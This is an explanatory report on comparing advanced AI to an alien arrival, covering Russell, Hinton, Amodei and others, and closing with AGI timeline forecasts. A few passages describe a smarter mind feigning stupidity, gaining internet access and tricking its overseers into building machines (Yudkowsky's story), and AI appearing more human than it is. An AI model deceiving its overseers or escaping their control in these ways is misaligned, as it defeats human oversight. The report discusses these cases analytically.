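# First contact with aliens as a comparison for advanced AI: how people and institutions respond to a more intelligent entity

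## What is the first-contact comparison, and where did it come from?

The first-contact comparison uses an imagined meeting between humanity and intelligent aliens to think about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Scientists and writers have drawn it in several forms since 2013, most often to argue that people are doing too little to prepare for machines more capable than themselves. The best-known version comes from a short article that Hawking, Tegmark and colleagues (2014) wrote for the Huffington Post that April. Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists, and the fourth writer, Stuart Russell, was a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook. The four asked readers to suppose that a superior alien civilisation sent us a text message saying it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that we probably wouldn't just tell the aliens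 to call when they got here and promise to leave the lights on, but that humanity was doing more or less that about AI.

The article was a response to the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, in which a murdered AI researcher's mind lives on in a computer and soon surpasses human abilities. The Independent, a British newspaper, ran the same piece on 1 May as *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. The alien comparison comes near the end, after a short argument. Hawking and his co-authors argued that no physical law stops matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could go on improving its own design. In the short term, they wrote, the effects of AI depend on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. The outcome might be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.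 They used the alien message to say that experts were not hard at work on the problem, despite these stakes.

Their fairly narrow complaint was that little serious research on these questions went on outside non-profit institutes, four of which they named. They proposed no law or treaty for superhuman AI, and closed by saying that all of us should ask what we could do now to improve the odds.

### The terms

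A thought experiment uses an imagined case to draw out a judgement about a real one. In this one, the reader imagines the message, considers what governments and scientists should do about it, and applies that judgement to AI. The argument is that we would prepare urgently for superior aliens who said they were coming, that the arrival of AI that surpasses us would be a comparable event, and that we should therefore prepare for AI as urgently. This report calls this the announced-arrival argument. It is only one use of the first-contact comparison, and a person can reject the argument and still find the comparison useful for something else.

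The risky step in the comparison is applying a conclusion about aliens to AI. A disanalogy is a difference between two compared things that weakens a conclusion drawn from one to the other. Many differences don't do this. For example, aliens would come by spacecraft and AI comes out of data centres, but that has no obvious bearing on how much we should prepare. A difference that plausibly does affect how much we should prepare is that people build AI, and could in principle build it differently or later.

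Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, though the definition is disputed. The Spectator's interview *We may be history* (2023) defines AGI as AI at least as competent as a human thinker. Aleksandar Vakanski, who teaches at the University of Idaho, uses the term for the ability to learn new tasks and treats human-level intelligence as a later stage of AGI. By his definition, AGI could exist for some time before any machine met the Spectator's standard.

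Superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. The "superior" aliens of the 2014 article correspond to superintelligence rather than AGI. Writers switch between the two terms because many of them expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI. Vakanski estimates a gap of years, or perhaps much less. If the gap is long, AI would have no single arrival date like the one the aliens give.

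SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, is carried out mainly by astronomers who look for signals or other signs of technology. Lineweaver (2016) describes one such effort, Breakthrough Listen, which aimed to build more sensitive radio receivers and whose participants included Hawking. A sister project, Breakthrough Message, aimed to design a digital message that Earth could send. People who listen for signals have a practical reason to ask what should happen if they hear one, and Lineweaver asked whether we should answer.

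### Russell's talk and his email

The image is older than the article that made it famous. Russell, in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on the control of AI, traces it to a talk he gave in November 2013 at the Dulwich Picture Gallery, an art museum in south London. His audience consisted mostly of retired people with no scientific training, so he kept the talk non-technical. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity:

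- a catastrophe, such as an asteroid or a pandemic, kills everyone
- medicine ends ageing and we live forever
- we invent faster-than-light travel
- a superior alien civilisation visits us
- we invent superintelligent AI

He gave the prize to AI, because he thought it would help us avoid the catastrophe and achieve the long lives and the fast ships, if they were possible at all. He then told the audience that the arrival of superintelligent AI was in many ways analogous to the arrival of superior aliens, but much more likely. He asked what would happen if the aliens gave notice that they would be here in thirty to fifty years. He said "pandemonium" was too mild a word for how people would react, and "underwhelming" was too mild for the actual response to AI.

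For a later talk, Russell turned this into an exchange of emails, which he printed in the book. A sender with an address near the star Sirius warns humanity, care of the United Nations, to expect an arrival in thirty to fifty years. The automatic reply is that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns. Whoever promises to leave the lights on in the earlier joke has at least read the message and is complacent about it, whereas an out-of-office reply is sent without anyone reading the message. The immediate target in 2014 was the experts, who were supposedly doing everything possible, while in the email it is humanity as a whole.

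Russell qualified the comparison from the start, telling the Dulwich audience that we have some say over AI, as we would not over aliens. A profile of him in Time extended the comparison, remarking that he had spent the first half of his career hastening the arrival of the metaphorical aliens. In the original scenario, nobody on Earth is helping to build the ship. The qualification can weaken the argument, because AI's arrival is no longer a fixed date that we can only wait for. It can also support the argument, because preparation could change what arrives, which is a better reason to prepare than we would have with aliens whose character we couldn't affect.

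### Older roots

Russell used the aliens to dramatise a question he had been asking for years, which he credits to David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*. In the novel, a young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent critics what follows if everyone agrees with them. The question throws them because they had been more interested in combat than in truth. Russell thought AI researchers should be asked something similar, "What if you succeed?" He and Peter Norvig used almost the same words as the title of the closing section of their 1995 textbook, but they reached no firm conclusion there. By 2013 he considered it possibly the most important question facing humanity.

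Worry about machines that surpass their makers is much older. Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. The 2014 article credits the statistician Irving John Good, who wrote in 1965, with the idea that superhuman machines could repeatedly improve their own design.

Hawking came to the comparison through an earlier fear of aliens. Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, recalls that in 2010 Hawking warned, based on human history, that a more advanced civilisation would probably destroy us, and that in 2014 he said full AI could spell the end of the human race. Livio notes that these views, taken seriously, could imply that we should neither look for advanced aliens nor try to build superior machines. Hawking did not conclude that we should avoid looking for aliens, since he joined Breakthrough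 Listen.

Novelists had imagined first contact long before 2014. In Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), alien ships appear over the great cities of the world. Carl Sagan's *Contact* (1985) is about a radio message from the direction of the star Vega, which leaves people time to argue about what to do. The 2014 scenario is closer to Sagan's, with a signal first and a long interval after it. It is unclear whether any of the four writers had either novel in mind.

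### Hinton's aliens

Geoffrey Hinton has done more than anyone else to keep the comparison in use since then. His work on neural networks, the computer architecture behind today's AI, won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In May 2023, as news broke that he was leaving Google, he told The Spectator that it was as if aliens had landed and we hadn't quite realised it "because they speak very good English". A Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny had shaken him. He concluded that digital intelligence might be a better kind than ours, and thought it might overtake us in twenty years, or perhaps in five.

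In later versions of Hinton's comparison, the aliens are still in space. According to the host's summary of an interview on the programme Keen On America, *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, Hinton argued that we should be as concerned as if we had spotted an invasion fleet through a telescope. By December 2025, a blog post, *Why the "Godfather of AI" Fears His Own Creation* (2025), had attributed to him a fuller version, in which the fleet is about ten years away and the whole world, terrified, unites to prepare for it. Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree on the fleet, so they are safer evidence for that than for his exact words.

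The landed aliens stand for the chatbots of 2023, which talk so much like us that we miss how strange they are. The fleet stands for a superintelligence still to come. Everybody can see it coming, but nobody acts. The fleet also adds hostility to the comparison. The aliens of 2014 said only that they would arrive, and the article left open whether that would be good or bad, but an invasion fleet is hostile by definition. A reader who finds the later image more alarming may be responding to the word "invasion" rather than to any new fact about AI.

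The aliens' arrival date has also moved closer. Taken literally, Russell's 2013 notice had them arriving between 2043 and 2063, while Hinton's fleet, ten years away in 2025, would arrive around 2035. Neither date is a measurement. In July 2025, Hinton put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years at about 20 per cent and described all such numbers as gut feelings, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025).

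Despite that session's title, Hinton explained the danger by comparing AI to a tiger cub, which is cuddly now but a serious worry once it grows up. The cub fits AI better than the alien fleet does in one respect, because its owner chose to keep it and can still affect how it turns out. But the cub doesn't suggest superior intelligence, which is what makes the alien comparison useful.

The alien fleet comparison also doesn't cover everything that worries him. According to Fortune (2026), he warned in 2023 about bad actors and loss of human control, but by 2025 he was arguing that AI would cause mass unemployment while profits soared. The comparison suits the fear of losing control, but it is almost no help in understanding the economics, because alien invaders wouldn't be replacing workers to increase shareholders' profits.

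Hinton has kept using the comparison anyway. In a radio interview, he called AI an "alien technology" and compared AI to adults and humans to three-year-olds (Heren, *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans*, written for the British station LBC). On 26 May 2026 he gave a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with the same title as the July 2025 session (MIT IMES, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2026).

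### Three uses of the comparison

People compare AI to aliens in three ways, and much of the disagreement about the comparison comes from confusing them.

One use of the comparison is to accuse people of neglect. The 2014 article and Russell's email both make this announced-arrival argument. Literary Hub's *If Planet Death Doesn't Get Us, an AI Superintelligence Most Certainly Will* uses the 2014 line against people who hear that superintelligence won't come soon and conclude that it won't come at all. The same piece cites a survey of hundreds of AI experts whose median optimistic date for AGI was 2022 and whose median pessimistic date was 2075. We would expect an alien message to give a much narrower range. This report later considers whether the accusation holds despite that difference, which requires knowing what people would do about aliens and what they are doing about AI.

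The comparison can also be used to explore people's reactions without settling on a conclusion in advance. Russell could have used his question to the people at Dulwich this way if he had waited for their answers. They might have been terrified, hopeful, or mainly curious about who gets to speak for Earth. We can learn from such answers about the people giving them and what they expect of a stronger mind.

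The alien comparison is also used to describe what AI is. Hinton uses it this way in his remark about good English and in the abstract of another of his MIT talks, *Living with Alien Beings*. In the abstract, he proposes to explain why the public is not more scared, and he challenges the idea that language models are "just stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. Anyone who calls such a system an alien being is claiming that it has an unfamiliar kind of mind. That claim needs evidence about the machines, which is a separate question from whether governments have been slow.

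The 2014 complaint does not depend on AI having an inner life or deserving to be called "alien". Someone who rejects both ideas can still think that a machine able to outwit us is coming and that too few people are working on what to do when it arrives.

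## What reactions do people imagine when they run the thought experiment?

Russell and Hinton used the alien scenario to alarm people, but said little about what anyone should do in response. Other writers have worked through the scenario and variously recommend buying gold, drafting tax law, offering the aliens a moral code, becoming better people, and carrying on with slightly lower ambitions. Much of their disagreement arises because they give humanity different amounts of warning and make different assumptions about what the aliens want, how powerful they are, and whether anyone could stop them from coming.

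### Careers, savings and ambitions

The economist Tyler Cowen has asked which of your decisions would change, and which should, if you thought highly disruptive but non-hostile aliens would arrive within ten years. He asks about decisions rather than feelings such as fear, and since he rules out hostility, the answer can't simply be to build weapons.

Henry Oliver imagined his own reaction to first contact in *A simple question about space aliens*, which he wrote for The Common Reader during the Covid pandemic. He would start learning skills for a faster world with longer time horizons, perhaps by taking a job with lower pay now and better prospects later. His examples included the military, physics and a marketing job at Tesla. He might buy more gold and bonds, and a little silver. He thought politics would have to change because its incentives don't reward this kind of preparation, and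 he considered moving to New Zealand or Slovakia. But if he wanted to be where the aliens were, he would go to South East Asia, perhaps Singapore, because he assumed they wouldn't be fooled into thinking America or China were the most important countries in the world.

Some of this is playful, but Oliver also remarked that his family was already living through something non-hostile and highly disruptive. They were coping with the pandemic because he had a remote job, had bought gold two years earlier, and could manage childcare and make bread at home, and he planned for aliens in much the same way. Other people who answer Cowen will probably also draw on a disruption they remember, since Cowen doesn't say what the disruption consists of. Oliver suspected that the question had a hidden meaning as well as the plain one, but he didn't say what it was or mention AI.

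Cowen considered a related question on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *How should you change your life decisions if we are being watched* (April 2026). He supposes that alien drone probes are already here and nobody knows what the aliens want. He advises against praying to them, and wonders what exactly you would insure against. His main advice is to lower your ambitions slightly. If the aliens destroy us, the work we do now will come to nothing. If they have come to keep us on Earth, we should put less into space travel, though we might put more into keeping the Earth safe, since we would have fewer places to escape to. More generally, human effort counts for less in a galaxy that contains such powerful beings. He recommends only a small reduction because people may need their energy to deal with the upheaval, and because nobody can predict the aliens' behavior well enough to justify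 living very differently.

### The cable to the Prime Minister

The announced-arrival argument depends only a little on private decisions, because the "we" who would prepare are mostly governments. In *First Contact ‑ minus 1,825 Days*, the British businessman Piers Linney tried to imagine their response in detail. A secret cable warns the Prime Minister of contact with a superintelligence in five to ten years (1,825 days is five years). The visitor is an apparently benign AI that promises cures, abundant energy and machines that outperform people at mental and physical work. Until it arrives, it will release knowledge and abilities gradually so that people have time to adapt.

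In Linney's thought experiment, the Cabinet is in permanent session within the hour and the United Nations is assembling emergency commissions. Linney writes that we would be mobilising everything. In this report, mobilisation means a large, fast shift of public money, law and attention towards one threat or event. Linney's detailed plan for government is much more modest. Ministers publish a readiness framework, set up a task force, run exercises and agree with allies how to share information in a crisis. They test how the tax system would cope with less income from wages, and they draft laws to hold until agreed warning signs appear. This is contingency planning rather than mobilisation, though it is sensible enough if the visitor is friendly and the date is vague.

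Linney expects a more dramatic reaction from investors, who would respond to every rumour about the date. They would sell shares in businesses that charge by the hour for human thinking and buy shares in the owners of computing power, energy and data. Boards would hold more cash, try out each new tool within weeks and retrain their staff. Futurism's *Taking UFOs Seriously* recounts a far calmer forecast from Cowen, who argued in a Bloomberg column that most market prices wouldn't move much if aliens were among us, because they didn't seem determined to influence events on Earth. The two forecasts are compatible because Linney's visitor, unlike Cowen's aliens, has promised to outperform human workers, and investors would price in that change.

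Linney expects some people to respond to an alien visitor by withdrawing in fear, and others to retrain, start small businesses with the new technology or help their neighbours adapt. But he predicts that most will carry on with their careers and finances as if nothing had changed, because the first waves of technology look harmless. This fits poorly with his question of why we aren't mobilising for AI when we would mobilise for a visitor. The contrast holds, if at all, only for governments, investors and boards. He blames the inaction on AI partly on a poor grasp of exponential growth. A task that is 1 per cent complete looks far from finished, but if progress doubles every year it will pass 100 per cent in seven years. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the doubling continues.

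### The country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put a similar problem to a single official. *The Adolescence of Technology* opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's *Contact*, in which a panel asks an astronomer who might represent humanity what one question she would put to the aliens. She would ask how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Amodei wishes we had their answer. His aliens are survivors whose advice we could use, and the danger comes from our own immaturity.

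When he turns to the threat itself, he replaces the aliens with people. In the essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered on 26 January, he asks readers to suppose that a literal "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in the world around 2027. It has perhaps 50 million inhabitants, all of them much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and it can take ten mental steps for every one of ours. The reader is the national security adviser of a major state, and Amodei lists what the adviser should worry about:

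- the country may have hostile aims and the means to dominate the world
- it may follow anyone's instructions, including those of terrorists
- a dictator or a rogue company may have built it in order to seize power
- it may trade peacefully and still cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth
- the rapid changes it sets off may destabilise society

Amodei expects that a competent official would warn the country's leader of "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century", and perhaps ever. This is his guess at what an imagined official would write about an imagined country, not his verdict on the AI of January 2026. He does apply it to AI, though, adding that it would be absurd to shrug off the threat and that many American policymakers seem to be doing so.

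Amodei's proposals were mild compared with that sentence. He wanted limited rules while evidence accumulates, and controls on chip exports to slow authoritarian states. He wrote that stronger action would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. The adviser in the thought experiment doesn't have to wait for such evidence, because the country already exists. Amodei's readers have to decide how much to do about a country that may or may not appear, based on a warning from someone whose company is trying to build it.

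### Bargaining, better behaviour and wonder

An official who can't defeat the aliens might try to negotiate with them. *Interspecies diplomacy as a potentially productive lens on AGI alignment* (2022) is a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI do what people intend. It describes a scenario in which humanity has ten years' warning that aliens will arrive. We know only that they are extremely intelligent and could destroy the planet in an instant. The post then asks how an emu or a monkey would negotiate with humans, since we would be in roughly the same position.

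The first suggestion is a moral framework that every species could accept, perhaps based on the idea that information is sacred. Aliens who believed this would have a reason to preserve us, because human minds hold a great deal of information that nobody could compress without loss. The author admits that he or she has no exact way to measure information and that the principle might give hard drives a high moral standing. Another approach is to learn what the aliens value and appeal to it diplomatically, as a dog does when it wants attention. We could also trade, perhaps by offering entertainment, though the author doubts that we could plan this without knowing what an AGI would want. Some people would choose to fight, and they would lose. The last idea is a worldwide ban on developing AGI, led by the Chinese or American government.

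No government can outlaw an alien fleet that has already set out, so the ban doesn't fit the alien story. It is on the list because the thought experiment is really about AI. It is also the only option that doesn't depend on the stronger party's goodwill or on winning a war.

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), Jean-Paul Van Belle of the University of Cape Town imagines alien ships that will reach Earth in 2040, having intercepted all our broadcasts and scanned the whole internet. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.) Van Belle asks whether we would go on fighting and broadcasting our wars, or try to deserve good treatment by becoming better people before the ships arrived.

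Van Belle uses the ships to introduce the question of how a sentient superintelligence might judge us, and suggests eight moral principles it might hold. One is that the machine treats people well because it hopes its own, more powerful successor will treat it well. He is fairly confident of that one. He has little confidence that the machine would feel any duty to its makers, and he expects it to put its own needs before ours. He also drafts a scorecard that grades humanity's help in creating such a machine, with the best mark for the money invested and a minus for the purposes humanity's AI systems serve. He concedes that no empirical evidence supports the principles and that his confidence levels are subjective.

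The exercise assumes a machine that is sentient, has moral beliefs and acts on them. If it isn't like that, our good behaviour won't impress it. But our behaviour could still matter, because developers train AI systems on what people write, whereas aliens would only watch our broadcasts. Van Belle recommends keeping hateful and violent material in the training data to the minimum that a worldly system needs, which might be good advice even if the machine never judges anybody. He concludes that the imminent arrival of superior aliens would probably prompt humanity to act collectively, and that AI has not yet done so to any great extent. He offers no evidence for the claim about aliens, which is the premise on which the announced-arrival argument most depends.

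In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats fear as a reasonable but incomplete reaction to a more powerful species. He thinks meeting a new kind of mind would also be incredible, and he wishes there were more room for curiosity and gentleness. He admires a scene in the film *Arrival* in which scientists hold up a whiteboard with the word "human" on it and an alien replies in ink. As a warning, he cites the documentary *Grizzly Man*, about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among Alaskan bears he loved and refused to carry bear spray. In 2003 a bear killed him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks AI will be harder to read than bears, because developers train it to seem human and it may have its own reasons to seem more human than it is.

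### When people are the smarter side

In *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about the dangers of AI, reverses the roles and makes humans the more intelligent side. He describes an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to change in brightness, one every second, in a pattern aimed at our planet. Nearly all the world's brainpower goes into decoding it. Someone posts the data online despite warnings that it might be harmful, because people reason that anything able to dim the stars could kill them anyway. The pattern is a picture, and another follows ten years later. From the first few pictures, physicists work out much of the physics of a universe with five spatial dimensions.

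Thousands of years later, people understand that the alien senders are trying to teach them the word "rock". The aliens are slow and not very bright, and our universe is almost certainly a simulation on their computer. Humanity decides to pretend to be stupid. It persuades the aliens to give it internet access, learns their science, and tricks one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. The aliens never suspect anything. By then, half a billion years have passed for the humans and three days for the aliens.

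Yudkowsky's stated moral is that a much better mind could learn far more from far less evidence. He argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. Unlike the other versions, the story also imagines people not reacting at all. The aliens are in the position we would be in with a superintelligent AI, and they don't panic, negotiate or mobilise because they have no idea that anything is happening. The story illustrates what an enormous gap in speed could do, but it is a weak forecast about AI because it gives no reason to expect such a gap. Its captives have an entire universe to think and experiment in, whereas an AI begins with whatever computers its owners provide. Weaker systems would also come first, and their failed attempts to escape might alert people.

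### The settings side by side

The table compares the versions on five settings. For Yudkowsky's story, it takes the position of the slow aliens.

| Version | Notice | Certainty of arrival | Known intentions | Gap in power | Can anyone prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen's question in The Common Reader | Up to ten years | Assumed | Disruptive, not hostile | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cowen's probes in Marginal Revolution | None | Already here | Unknown | Large | Too late |
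| Linney's cable | Five to ten years | Expected | Apparently benign | Beyond our understanding | No |
| Amodei's country | None; it appears around 2027 | Assumed | Unknown | 50 million geniuses, ten times our speed | Too late for the adviser |
| The interspecies diplomacy post | Ten years | Certain | Unknown | Could destroy Earth in an instant | Aliens no, AGI perhaps |
| Van Belle's ships | Until 2040 | Assumed | Unknown | Highly superior | Not considered |
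| Yudkowsky's story | None | Already under way | Hidden | Roughly sixty billion times faster | Yes, but the aliens see no need |

### Changing one setting at a time

Linney's cable is a convenient baseline because it fixes all five settings. If the Prime Minister instead has forty years' notice, as Russell's aliens would give, most of Linney's plan can wait, since no company needs extra cash that early. The best investments are slow ones, such as basic research and educating people now at school. With one year's notice, the government has little time to draft laws and must rely mostly on existing ones. But if the aliens have already been here for some time and done nothing, the situation is less urgent, and Cowen's advice to carry on looks about right.

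If the cable is doubtful and advisers put the chance of a visit at one in ten, it still makes sense to run exercises and keep draft laws on file, because these cost little. Abolishing income tax in advance would be foolish. Omaar (2023), in *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse Is As Preposterous*, was more doubtful still and used the comparison to argue against preparing, the reverse of its usual purpose. AI leaders and researchers had just signed a statement urging policymakers to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war and pandemics. Omaar called this catastrophising, and compared preparing for an AI apocalypse to preparing for an alien invasion, which most people would think absurd. The announced-arrival argument avoids this objection only by assuming that the aliens have said they are coming. Van Belle cites estimates of under 1 per cent for an alien invasion in the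 near future and 20 to 80 per cent for sentient AGI within a few decades. Odds like those for AGI make ridicule a poor reason for doing nothing, but the range is so wide that it gives little guidance on how much to do.

A hostile visitor would shift the government's effort from tax and welfare to defence, and would make Linney's calm public briefings much harder to give. Officials would have to decide how much to publish and who should speak for humanity. *Ten decisions that could shake the world*, a paper in the journal *Space Policy*, includes both among the decisions policymakers would face after contact. A benign visitor could still cause serious problems. In Amodei's fourth worry, a country that only wants to trade could put millions of people out of work. A visitor could also kill us without hating us. Grace Kind's *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* lists among the dangers both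 deliberate killing and the destruction of our habitat by aliens who extract resources or remake the planet for themselves. The cable's assurance that the visitor is benign is weak evidence, since a visitor with bad intentions would say the same to seem harmless, just as Yudkowsky's humans played dumb.

The gap in power determines which of these responses could work. Defence and trade are both realistic when the two sides are nearly equal. Trade can also work across quite a large gap, but only if the weaker side has something the stronger side wants. Monkeys on Bali, for example, steal tourists' belongings and exchange them for snacks. A gap in speed also gives the slower side less time to respond. While Amodei's adviser spends three days on a decision, the country of geniuses gets the equivalent of a month. That is a serious handicap, but the adviser still has time to act. In Yudkowsky's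 story, the faster side gets half a billion years in the same three days, so only precautions the aliens had taken before contact could have helped them.

Finally, suppose that the Prime Minister could stop the visitor from coming. The first decision would then be whether to let it come, and Linney's readiness framework would be the fallback. Linney skips that decision because he considers the arrival of AGI inevitable. Amodei wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable, because rival companies and authoritarian states would carry on. Van Belle likewise expects well-funded developers to continue more or less unhindered, and concludes that better-intentioned ones shouldn't hold back too much. These are claims about competition between people. Governments have no influence over a ship that is already on its way, but they can at least try to change how people compete,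 with treaties or with the export controls that Amodei himself favours.

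## Does the comparison show that we are reacting too little to AI?

The announced-arrival argument takes up only a few lines in the 2014 article, and not many more in Russell's emails. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If superior aliens announced that they were coming, we would mobilise.
2. The arrival of AI that surpasses us is like the arrival of those aliens in the respects that affect how much we should prepare.
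3. We are not mobilising for AI.
4. Therefore, we are reacting too little to AI.

The conclusion doesn't follow as the argument stands, because premise 1 is about what people would do about aliens and the conclusion is about what they should be doing about AI. If the aliens' message set off a rush to buy gold, that wouldn't show that we should buy gold now. The argument works only if mobilisation would also be a sensible response to the aliens. Most readers will probably grant that, and the simplest repair is to change "would" to "should" in premise 1.

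Changing the premise from "would prepare" to "should prepare" also means that the argument no longer depends on a shaky prediction about how the public would react. Centauri Dreams' *The Enigma of Contact* (2010) mentions a 2002 Roper poll in which most Americans were comfortable with the discovery of an alien culture, and even excited about it. Discovering aliens isn't the same as hearing that they are on their way, but the poll is a reason to doubt that everyone would rush to prepare.

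Premise 3 was plausible in 2014, when Hawking and his co-authors said that little serious research went on outside a few non-profit institutes. Hinton was still making a similar complaint in July 2025, saying that regulation was coming much too slowly and that very little was being done about the threat to humanity's survival, according to Digital Watch. But by September 2026, Amodei had publicly called for slower development and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told his staff he was open to it, as the Greek news site Insider.gr reported in *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;* ("Will we all die from artificial intelligence?"). Judging whether such steps are too little requires some idea of how large a response AI deserves. That depends on premise 2, so the argument rests mostly on that premise.

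### A worked example

Suppose an alien fleet is certain to arrive in ten years, with a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control over our future. AI that surpasses us has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in that time, and the same 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it does. A sceptic thinks both AI figures are far too high and puts them at 10 per cent and 2 per cent. Multiplying the chance of arrival by the chance of disaster gives an overall risk of 20 per cent from the aliens and 10 per cent from AI, or 0.2 per cent from AI on the sceptic's figures.

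| Case | Chance of arrival within ten years | Chance of disaster if it arrives | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien fleet | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| AI, on the higher estimate | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| AI, on the sceptic's estimate | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |

These numbers are only illustrative. On the higher estimate, AI is half as dangerous as the fleet, and a government that would mobilise against a 20 per cent chance of disaster would struggle to justify doing almost nothing about a 10 per cent chance. The possibility that advanced AI might never arrive is therefore a weak excuse on its own. On the sceptic's estimate, however, AI is a hundred times less dangerous than the fleet, so the sceptic can consistently want mobilisation for the aliens and a far smaller effort for AI.

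That smaller effort needn't be trivial. If the disaster is extinction, a 0.2 per cent chance of it amounts to 16 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. So the sceptic can reject the demand to prepare for AI as urgently as we would for aliens and still accept the narrower complaint, made in 2014, that too little research was being done.

The sceptic's doubts about danger also reduce the overall danger more than the doubts about arrival do. Lowering only the chance of arrival, from 50 to 10 per cent, brings the overall danger to 2 per cent, while lowering only the chance of disaster, from 20 to 2 per cent, brings it to 1 per cent. Public arguments about AI often concentrate on dates, but people who agree on the date can still disagree widely about how much to do.

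We can't choose between these estimates by thinking harder about aliens, so both numbers for AI have to come from somewhere else. Russell and the others stipulated that the aliens were coming. On what would happen after they arrived, Centauri Dreams points out that human history shows how cultures have fared against superior technology, but offers no precedent for meeting an entirely different kind of being.

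### When might AI arrive?

Several groups published AI forecasts in 2026, but they forecast different things. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May survey of a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. It counts a system as AGI only if it is on the market and beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panellists estimated when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

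AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth round in September 2026. The researchers answered in December 2024, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026), so the results were well over a year old on publication. The most recent forecast is from the AI Futures Project, a small group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's forecast dates much earlier.

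| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Automated researchers that an AI company would choose over the best human ones | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | Every occupation can be automated | 50% chance by 2098 |
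| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI as the institute defines it | Median of 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI as the institute defines it | Median of 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Some of the disagreement arises because the milestones differ. For example, a system could replace the staff of an AI company and still fall short of the institute's standard in law or accountancy. None of the milestones is quite superintelligence, which the superior aliens stand for.

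The two AI Impacts dates are harder to reconcile. They are 56 years apart, yet if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupations would be left. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, although differences in definition and wording probably explain part of it. Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. The year 2042 is a useful summary of many guesses, but it is far less certain than an arrival time announced by the crew of an approaching alien ship.

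We can check the worked example against the institute's figures. The median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it does, a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2039. Multiplying these gives about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, and presumably a somewhat lower chance in the next ten years. This is rough, because it combines medians from separate questions, but it puts the panel closer to the sceptic's 10 per cent than to the higher estimate of 50 per cent. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures forecast would probably think 50 per cent too low.

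### The dates keep moving

In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than humans by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the survey after that. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that most of the individual forecasters it tracked moved their AGI dates closer between 2023 and 2025. Several then moved them further away, including Amodei and the community on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. Between January and April 2026, every tracked forecaster who changed their date moved it closer.

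Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures was among them. In April he moved his forecast for when AI would replace an AI company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he still gave only a 50 per cent chance that automated AI researchers would arrive before 2029. By November he and all his co-authors thought these automated researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

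A report of 5 November by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, changed their minds. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The researchers concluded that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Lifland and colleagues add that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered a commercial secret.

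Others reacted more cautiously. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that shorter timelines were right but put the chance of automated AI researchers in 2027 at under 50 per cent. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of this kind rest on the wrong data, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear right answers and AI does much worse on the messy work inside companies. By his account, the length of workplace tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

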